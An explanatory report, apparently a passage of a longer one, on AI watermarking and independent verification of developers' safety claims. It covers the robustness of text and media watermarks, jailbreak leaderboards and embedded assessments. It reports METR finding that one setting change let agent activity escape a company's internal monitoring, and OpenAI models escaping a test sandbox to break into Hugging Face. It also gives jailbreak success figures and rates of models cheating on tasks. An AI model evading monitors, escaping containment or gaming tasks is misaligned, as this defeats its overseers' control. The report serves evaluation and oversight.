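SynthID Text can survive small changes because the detector averages evidence from the whole passage. But each token's scores depend on a five-token window, so changing one token also disturbs the scores of the four after it. Changing 5% of tokens at random leaves about 77% of the windows intact (0.95^5), and changing 25% leaves about 24%. Google lets deployers choose a longer window, which makes the mark easier to detect in unedited text but more fragile.

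In OpenAI's tests, detection of textGrain fell to 17% after changes to a quarter of the words. A careful editor could easily change that much without trying to hide anything. Google and Anthropic also warn that thorough rewriting weakens their marks, but their public guidance gives no detection rates. Without these rates, it is hard to estimate how likely a mark described as "robust to light editing" is to be detected in a particular document.

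Translating Claude's text with another tool may remove the watermark. When Claude translates a person's text, the whole translation carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices using Claude to tidy or translate releases that people had drafted could put an AI signature on them. The concern is justified for translation but less serious for proofreading, where Claude may change too few words for the detector to find anything.

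A detected mark shows that Claude probably processed some version of the text, but not who had the ideas. A teacher checking whether a student wrote an essay could get a correct detection and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### False alarms

At the 1% false-positive rate in OpenAI's tests, a university that checks 2,000 essays written entirely by people would wrongly flag about 20. OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of false positives and missed watermarks.

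The risk of a false positive grows when nobody knows which model might have produced a text, because more detectors have to be tried. Suppose an editor uses ten companies' detectors, each with its own key and a 1% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, about 9.6% of texts written by people will trigger at least one detector. Keeping the overall rate near 1% would require a rate of about 0.1% for each detector, which would then miss more watermarked text.

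Reliability also depends on the type of detector. Google supplies a Bayesian detector with SynthID Text, but the error rate a deployer chooses for it may not hold for writing unlike its training examples. *TextSeal* (2026), which introduces a competing watermark, rejects this detector in its comparison because a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. It instead uses a statistical test based on how the scores are known to behave in unmarked text. This test seems the better choice for disciplinary or legal cases, provided it counts repeated phrases only once. Otherwise, if a song's chorus happened to score highly by chance, each repetition would count as new evidence of a watermark.

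### Forgery

A secret key makes it harder to forge a watermark, for example to pass off an invented quotation as Gemini's. Neither Google's guidance for deployers nor Anthropic's explanations of Claude's mark includes a success rate for forgery, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strong this protection is.

A person can also mislead readers by editing marked text, without forging a watermark. If a marked answer about a medicine gives a dose of 5 mg and someone changes it to 50 mg, the detector will almost certainly still find the mark in the rest of the answer. Because such a watermark survives small edits, it is useful for tracing text but cannot show that the wording is unchanged. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* proposes using two kinds of mark together, one to identify the source and the other to reveal changes.

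### Images, audio and video

Software can add a watermark to an image after a model has generated it. Developers commonly train two neural networks for this. The *encoder* takes an image and a message and produces a nearly identical image that contains the message. The *decoder* tries to read the message back. During training, the developer crops, compresses or otherwise alters the images before the decoder sees them, and penalises visible changes and wrongly read bits. The encoder learns to spread the message through the image in a form that survives these alterations.

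A detector that only checks whether a mark is present can tolerate many errors. Suppose it looks for a particular 64-bit pattern and accepts any image that matches at least 50 bits. If unmarked images produce random bits, only about one in 280,000 will pass by chance, while a marked image can have 14 wrong bits and still pass. If the watermark carries a user's ID, as SenseTime's 256-bit message might, the detector has to recover every bit correctly.

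SynthID hides a watermark in the pixels of images and video and in the frequency components of audio. Google DeepMind (2024) described marking every frame of a video, so a short clip should still contain marked frames. The public detector shows which segments of a video or audio recording carry the watermark.

The best published result for SynthID on images comes from Google DeepMind's own tests of a variant called SynthID-O. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that SynthID-O detected 99.72% of marked images under the worst alterations in the test, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The next-best method detected 83.37%. This result is more informative than SenseTime's 99% because it includes a false-positive rate and a comparison with another method. But the public detector may use a different version and threshold, and Google gives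 no error rates in the detector's FAQ, saying only that false alarms are very rare and that heavy compression or editing makes detection less accurate.

An AI tool that edits a real photograph can also watermark it, so a positive result may only mean that someone used AI for a small edit, such as removing a lamppost from the background.

### Visible labels and signed metadata

People often use "watermark" for any sign that content came from AI, but companies use three quite different methods.

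| | Visible label | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | On or beside the content | In the file's information fields | In the pixels, sound or choice of words |
| Who can read it | Anyone who sees it | Anyone with compatible software | Anyone with access to the detector |
| What it can tell them | Whatever the label states | Who signed the file and which tool made or changed it | That a mark is present, and sometimes a short message |
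| Main weakness | Copies may leave it out | Screenshots and file conversion may discard it | Heavy changes weaken it, and detection is never certain |

C2PA is the most widely used standard for signed metadata. A company's software attaches a note to the file and signs the note with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the note and whether anybody has altered it since. Anthropic adds C2PA metadata to image files that Claude creates and offers a free tool for reading it.

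OpenAI began using both C2PA and SynthID for its images in May 2026, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reported. The combination makes sense because C2PA metadata can hold details that don't fit in a faint SynthID watermark, while the watermark can survive a screenshot that discards the metadata. Plain text pasted into an email has no file to hold metadata, so detection depends on the watermark alone.

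### Downloaded weights and built-in marks

The SynthID Text watermark is not part of Gemma's weights, so deployers who download the model can leave it out. Hugging Face's software adds the watermark only when a deployer supplies settings for it.

Researchers have tried to solve this by building a mark into the weights. One method makes small, secret changes to the numbers in the model's last layer, so that it slightly favours certain tokens whoever runs it. In experiments with two of Meta's older OPT models, which have 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the strongest attack tested reduced detection to 50% only when the text's quality score had fallen to zero out of 100. The researchers also proved that the mark is hard to remove, assuming that attackers know too little about good text to train an equally good model themselves. That assumption is reasonable for most individuals, but not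 for a company with its own model.

Ordinary fine-tuning may be a bigger problem for built-in watermarks in practice than deliberate attacks. A bank that trains a model on its own letters isn't trying to remove the watermark, but the training changes the model's weights and does nothing to preserve it. Researchers have trained models on watermarked text so that they reproduce the watermark, and found that it faded after further training on normal text. A built-in watermark would therefore need testing on fine-tuned copies as well as the original model, and the evidence so far does not justify relying on one.

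A model trained on watermarked text can pick up a detectable trace of the watermark. TextSeal is meant partly to help developers use this trace to find out whether someone has trained a new model on their model's output. This could help an AI company protect its investment, but it would be much less useful to a reader who wants to know where a single paragraph came from.

### Access to detectors

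Google describes three levels of access for deployers that run SynthID Text themselves. They can keep the detector entirely private, let outsiders send it text through an API, or publish it for anyone to download. For the main hosted services, access depends on the type of content:

| Content | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Text from Gemini | No public tool |
| Text from Claude | Eligible organisations in a private preview |
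| Text marked with textGrain | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
| Text from a deployer's own Gemma model | Whoever the deployer allows |
| Images, video and audio with SynthID from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA or Kakao | Anyone with a suitable account |

Those eligible to apply for Anthropic's detector include regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and some companies that need to check their own Claude output. A private individual who receives a suspicious letter cannot use any of the text detectors for the hosted services.

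Google's public detector for media opened on 6 October 2026. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, points out that people previously had to know which company's tool to try, because Gemini recognised only media from Google's models and OpenAI's website recognised only media from OpenAI's. The new portal checks for marks from several companies at once, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as the next partner. The public version does not cover text, although ITdaily's *Google launches SynthID detector for recognizing AI-generated content* described the 2025 trial version as doing so.

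A clean result on the portal is weak evidence that a person made the file. The file may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or from one the portal doesn't yet cover. Google announced in May 2026 that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, was bringing SynthID to more of its content, but ElevenLabs was not among the four companies on the portal in October. A reporter who checked a suspicious voice recording there that month could have gotten a clean result just because the portal didn't cover ElevenLabs.

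Keeping the key on a company's servers protects it from forgers, but outsiders then have to trust the answers they get. They also cannot easily measure the error rate, because the portal has daily limits and its terms prohibit automated bulk checks. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would have to check about 3,000 unmarked files with no false alarms.

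Fairoze, Garg and Jha have worked on a text watermark that anyone could check. Public-key cryptography makes this possible in principle, because the developer can create marks with a private key and publish a different key that only verifies them. Readers could then check text without the developer's permission, and the published key would not help forgers. The likely drawback is that the text has to carry a complete digital signature, which takes up more room than a statistical bias and is easier to damage by editing.

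Outsiders can test whether a model uses a watermark without having the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes how to do this by sending a model many carefully chosen prompts and checking whether recent words influence its next words in the way a watermark would. The test reliably detected SynthID Text on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. It found no sign of the watermark in text from the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which agreed with what Google said at the time. Researchers could repeat the test on current Gemini models to check the correction in Google's forum, but it would not show the game's players whether a particular scene came from Gemini.

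## Who can verify a developer's safety claims independently?

Anyone can read a developer's published method, and anyone with access to a model can rerun public tests or write new ones. Safeguards inside a hosted service are much harder to verify, because the developer controls the system, can change it without notice and decides who can inspect it more closely. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work inside the company for a short time. Both have promised to do so again, but evaluators still need the companies' consent.

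| Form of checking | What an outsider needs | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a published method | A detailed report | Whether the test supports the claim | Results that differ from what the developer found |
| Rerunning a public test | The model, test items and scoring code | Whether the result is repeatable | Easy questions, or a model that trained on them |
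| Running a hidden test | The model and private test items | How the model handles requests its developer did not prepare for | The evaluator's own mistakes, which few others can check |
| Inside assessment | Access like an employee's, and time | Whether internal safeguards work as described | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Matching the tested system to the one in use | A fingerprint of the files, or a trustworthy record from the server | Whether the result applies to what people use | Any weakness in the test itself |

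Even a very good test may describe a system that nobody is using if the tested system doesn't match the deployed one, although a match by itself proves nothing about safety.

### Published methods and public tests

The easiest check is to read what a developer publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A careful reader can spot missing information, such as the test data behind SenseTime's percentages or the names of the safeguards in Meta's tests of Muse Glimmer, but can't tell from reading alone whether a developer left out a bad result.

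To check a result, somebody has to run the test again. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford ran five public tests on 24 models for *HELM Safety*. They released the first version in November 2024 because developers mostly reported results on a narrow set of tests that differed from company to company. Of the 120 possible results, developers and test creators had published only 17 for the current version of a model and nine for an earlier version. None of the five Llama models had a published result for its current version on any of the tests.

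HELM Safety's first version scored every model on every test, but its results are now out of date. Its models date from the time of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and developers have had two years to train on the public questions, deliberately or not. One of the five tests has only 100 prompts, so a perfect score on it would show only that the failure rate was below about 3%. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) is a similar, more recent project designed around the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

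A rerun is more informative if the test is *replayable*, meaning that the original tester shares everything needed to repeat each step, including the prompts, the exact model version and settings, the raw responses and the scoring code. Suppose a developer reports 20 failures in 1,000 requests. If the true rate is 2%, a rerun will usually find between 12 and 28 failures, because models choose their words partly at random. If an outsider finds 45, the shared records can help to explain the difference. The judge is the likely cause if the same responses receive different verdicts. If the same prompts produce very different responses, the likely cause is the model or its settings.

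Replaying a test also repeats its flaws. If the original prompts were too easy, every rerun will produce the same reassuring score.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has urged developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test models jointly before release instead of only testing their own. Tang also wants the public to look for new kinds of abuse, as in a bug bounty, so that society can judge the risks it faces. Replayable tests would suit joint testing because rival companies could check one another's results instead of taking them on trust. The companies would probably still have to keep the most dangerous prompts among themselves.

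### Gray Swan's private tests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. By early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. These are some of its November results:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
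| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

The misuse figures give the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get through, unless the company notices and closes the account first.

Gray Swan also collects new attacks through public competitions in which participants don't know which model they are attacking. From 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, so an average user's failure to break a model is poor evidence that a skilled attacker would fail.

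Because the questions are private, readers have to trust Gray Swan to have written sensible ones and scored the answers correctly. When the developer hosts the model, the questions also pass through its servers, where it could try to recognise and save them. An evaluator can reduce this risk by replacing the questions regularly, though this makes old and new scores harder to compare.

### FAR.AI's test of four hosted models

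FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested four leading hosted models under identical conditions in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) assembled jailbreaks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed with expert guidance. The test requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as *universal* if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

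| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided combinations were universal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) notes that developers had usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which doesn't show how the model compares with its competitors. Using the same attacks on all four models makes the ranking much more convincing.

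The two zero results are weaker evidence than the failures. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be about 300,000. FAR.AI also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

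The headline figures don't show how often the models refused harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. The results also apply only to the systems that FAR.AI tested in the week of 13 July, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

### Which safeguard stopped the attack?

FAR.AI tested whole systems, so its tests don't show what blocked a given request. Any of the safeguards GovAI lists, from filtered training data to monitoring and access controls, could have contributed to the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

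Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a system with two safeguards, and ten succeed. Each safeguard might have stopped 90% of the attacks that reached it, leaving 100 after the first and ten after the second. Or one might have stopped 99% and the other none. The two cases look the same from outside, but in the second, the system has no defence left if an attacker finds a way around its only working safeguard.

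A successful attack is more informative than a failed one, because it shows that every active safeguard failed to stop that request. To measure each safeguard separately, an evaluator must run the same attacks with that safeguard switched off. On a hosted service, only the developer can switch it off. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute asks for a version of the model trained only to be helpful, alongside the ordinary one, so that evaluators can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

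OpenAI's good result for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore can't vouch for gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model that deployers can download.

Cisco also publishes a security leaderboard, and it tests models in their base configuration without additional guardrails, according to Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. A model could rank high on Cisco's list and low on FAR.AI's, or the reverse. Cisco's scores are more useful than FAR.AI's to a deployer choosing a model to build on, but less useful for judging a finished service.

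### Embedded assessments

Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate".

In September 2026, GovAI and researchers from several other organisations proposed a more ambitious arrangement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues) recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. It focuses on how companies control the AI they use internally, for example to write code and train other models.

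METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. For example, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the activity could escape monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outsider sending prompts to Claude would almost certainly have missed it.

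METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how OpenAI's models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. This was apparently the same break-in that NVIDIA cited in arguing for open security tools. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working in a company's offices therefore does not guarantee evaluators enough access to answer the important questions.

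Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments instead of occasional visits, because internal systems change all the time. Evaluators should get the same access as staff who do similar work, and the company should explain any refusal to give them more. The evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the rest of the text and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government if that failed.

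The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed their companies to assessments by outside evaluators embedded in their offices, and Anthropic's are to be ongoing. This is a significant improvement on testing through an API, but an evaluator who works in the same office for years may become reluctant to criticise the people there. Rotating staff or using several organisations would help.

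The proposal focuses on internal use, but evaluators with the same access could also answer questions about bundled tools. An evaluator at Google could test the SynthID detector with the secret keys that outsiders lack, and one at Meta could have learned which filters, if any, the company used in its tests of Muse Glimmer.

### Is the tested system the one people use?

When a guard model's weights are downloadable, an outsider can check whether a copy matches the tested version by using a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If an evaluator publishes the hash of the model it tested, a deployer can compare it with the hash of its own copy. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different hash. A match doesn't verify the deployer's policy, threshold or other settings, which can greatly affect safety.

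Users of a hosted model never see its files, so they can't tell from a name such as "GPT-5.6" whether the weights, filters and instructions have changed since last month. When GPT-5.6 came out, AI Governance Weekly advised companies to confirm whether their OpenAI products had received silent updates. An update may make the service safer, but tests run before it don't show whether it did.

Special hardware can produce a signed record of the software loaded on a server. An outsider could compare this record with one made during the evaluation, provided the evaluator knew what the recorded software contained. The developer would also have to show that users' requests went to that server, since it could run the approved version on one machine and send most users to another.

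An evaluator working inside the company can inspect the live system directly, which avoids part of this problem. Charnock and colleagues argue that remote copies are a poor substitute because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a copy matches the original, and the company would have to keep updating it. But even a direct inspection doesn't prove what the company will run later.

### Certificates, audits and grades

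A management certificate, such as the one for SenseTime's ethics committee, covers a company's process for reviewing risks, not the performance of its tools. A small team with almost no paperwork could build a far more accurate guard model than a company with excellent records.

GovAI has developed frameworks for compliance reviews, in which outsiders check whether a company is keeping its own safety commitments. If a company promised to test every model without its filters, a reviewer could look for records of those tests and perhaps inspect some of the results. These reviews can find broken commitments, but they don't assess whether the commitments are strong enough, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

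Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit compliance with its safety rules, as Charnock and colleagues explain. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the models themselves. The two approaches are complementary, but passing the Illinois audit would not replace the European test.

Overall company grades are also easy to misread as assessments of individual tools. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest grade and OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of external testers. Mistral came last. Its ranking is relevant to how far a deployer should trust its general approach to safety, but does not measure Shieldstral, which Mistral released the following month.

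### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes?

An evaluator can be outside a company and still depend on it. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers model developers evaluations with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". It therefore sells services to the kind of companies it ranks. A harsh public score might lose Gray Swan a customer or persuade the developer to buy more testing, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

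Gray Swan may also be rating its own work. Its 2 December changelog includes a prompt-injection result for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Because this version carries the evaluator's name, someone else should check the result. Gray Swan has an independence policy, which readers should consult before relying on such a comparison.

FAR.AI is a non-profit that has helped developers improve their safeguards. According to its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*, it also won a contract from the European Commission. Public money makes an evaluator less dependent on the companies it tests, though a government can also prefer certain results.

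Companies that sell security products have a commercial reason to show that models are insecure. F5 Labs, part of one such company, gave an xAI model a security score of 45.20, compared with 70.28 for the earlier Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues likewise found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3 when they searched at random, although Grok 4.5 had improved on biology. Similar conclusions from evaluators with different interests and methods are reassuring.

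Whoever chooses the scope of a test can affect how safe a model looks, even if every reported number is accurate. If FAR.AI had tested Grok 4.5 only on biology, where it found no universal jailbreaks, the model would have looked far better than it does across all five areas. A developer that commissions a test might choose its strongest area for innocent reasons, such as having finished that safeguard first. Evaluators should state who chose the scope and what they asked to test but could not.

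The right to publish matters just as much. Kaiyom and colleagues criticised the UK institute for reporting results on five models in 2024 without naming them, which made the results almost useless to anyone choosing a model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web reported that these agreements were voluntary and that companies could withdraw at any time.

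The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations before release. Under it, CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the agency missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore have delayed companies without always finishing its tests. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

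### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Some test material is dangerous, which is a reason to restrict the prompts but not the scores. The same reasoning applies to SenseTime's unpublished results. FAR.AI published counts and shortened examples and gave the full transcripts privately to the affected companies. Another trusted evaluator could check the full records without making them public.

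Developers also worry that an embedded evaluator might learn trade secrets by overhearing a conversation or seeing a system outside the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, separate workspaces and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. The researchers argue that, with strict enough conditions, evaluators could pose less risk than employees who can move straight to a rival. The argument is fairly persuasive, though such conditions could discourage some of the few people qualified to do the work.

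Security can be a reason to let evaluators work on site. If a remote evaluator has deep access to a model, somebody could steal the login details and perhaps copy the weights. Working on site reduces this risk because the evaluator can use the company's own machines and doesn't need to take data away. The European Central Bank's inspectors work under similar arrangements, in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems.

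Cost is a more serious obstacle. Developers have to vet and support evaluators, and few organisations have enough expertise. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company would save some time. Accidents are also expensive. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but nobody knows whether an earlier assessment would have found the problem.

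Finally, an evaluator may find something embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues think developers mostly have to accept this, since evaluations are meant to find problems. They do mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication, but these could make the public results misleading. If ten companies took part and the three with the worst findings withdrew, readers would see only the seven better reports. At a minimum, the evaluator should be free to announce that an assessment took place and that the company ended it.

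### Downloadable and hosted tools

Researchers can test a downloadable guard model without involving its developer. They can keep their prompts private, run as many tests as their computers allow, and save the exact version so that others can repeat the work. Outsiders found the large differences between guards' scores on different datasets this way. On a hosted service, the company can limit requests, close an account or retire the model before anyone can repeat a test.

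Even so, people don't test everything available. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) contrasts open-weight models with hosted ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, which come with detailed safety reports. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from Superagent.sh and published it to try to fill a gap that developers had left. But other researchers can download the same models and repeat the tests if they have the prompts and settings.

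Tests of a downloaded guard also don't show whether a particular chatbot runs it. To find out, researchers need to test the finished product or inspect the deployer's systems, where they face the same problems as with hosted models.

Watermarks are harder to test than guards, even when the code is public. A researcher can use a new key to measure how well SynthID Text survives editing, but can't test the detector for Gemini's text without Google's help.

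### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration called the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and described the statement as open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Japan's and the UK's, and nine companies. The tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, was no longer listed.

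Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep this second promise without changing its current practices. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", and neither document gives evaluators the right to demand one.

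The promise to publish results is more concrete. Signatories agreed to put their non-sensitive evaluation findings into a standard format and to create a public repository, which could contain results, testing protocols and tools. This could make it much easier to compare models and repeat tests. But the declaration doesn't establish who decides what is sensitive, so a company might be able to withhold a poor score along with the dangerous prompts that produced it.

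The declaration sets no shared risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as too weak. It also sets no minimum access or testing time for evaluators and doesn't mention watermarks. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but they don't promise to test open-weight models with the refusals removed.

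Among the developers that offer safety tools for downloadable models, OpenAI and Mistral signed the declaration. Meta, Google, Alibaba, NVIDIA and SenseTime were not on the Dutch government's list of signatories, so even the declaration's qualified promise of outside testing doesn't cover most of the bundles available to deployers.
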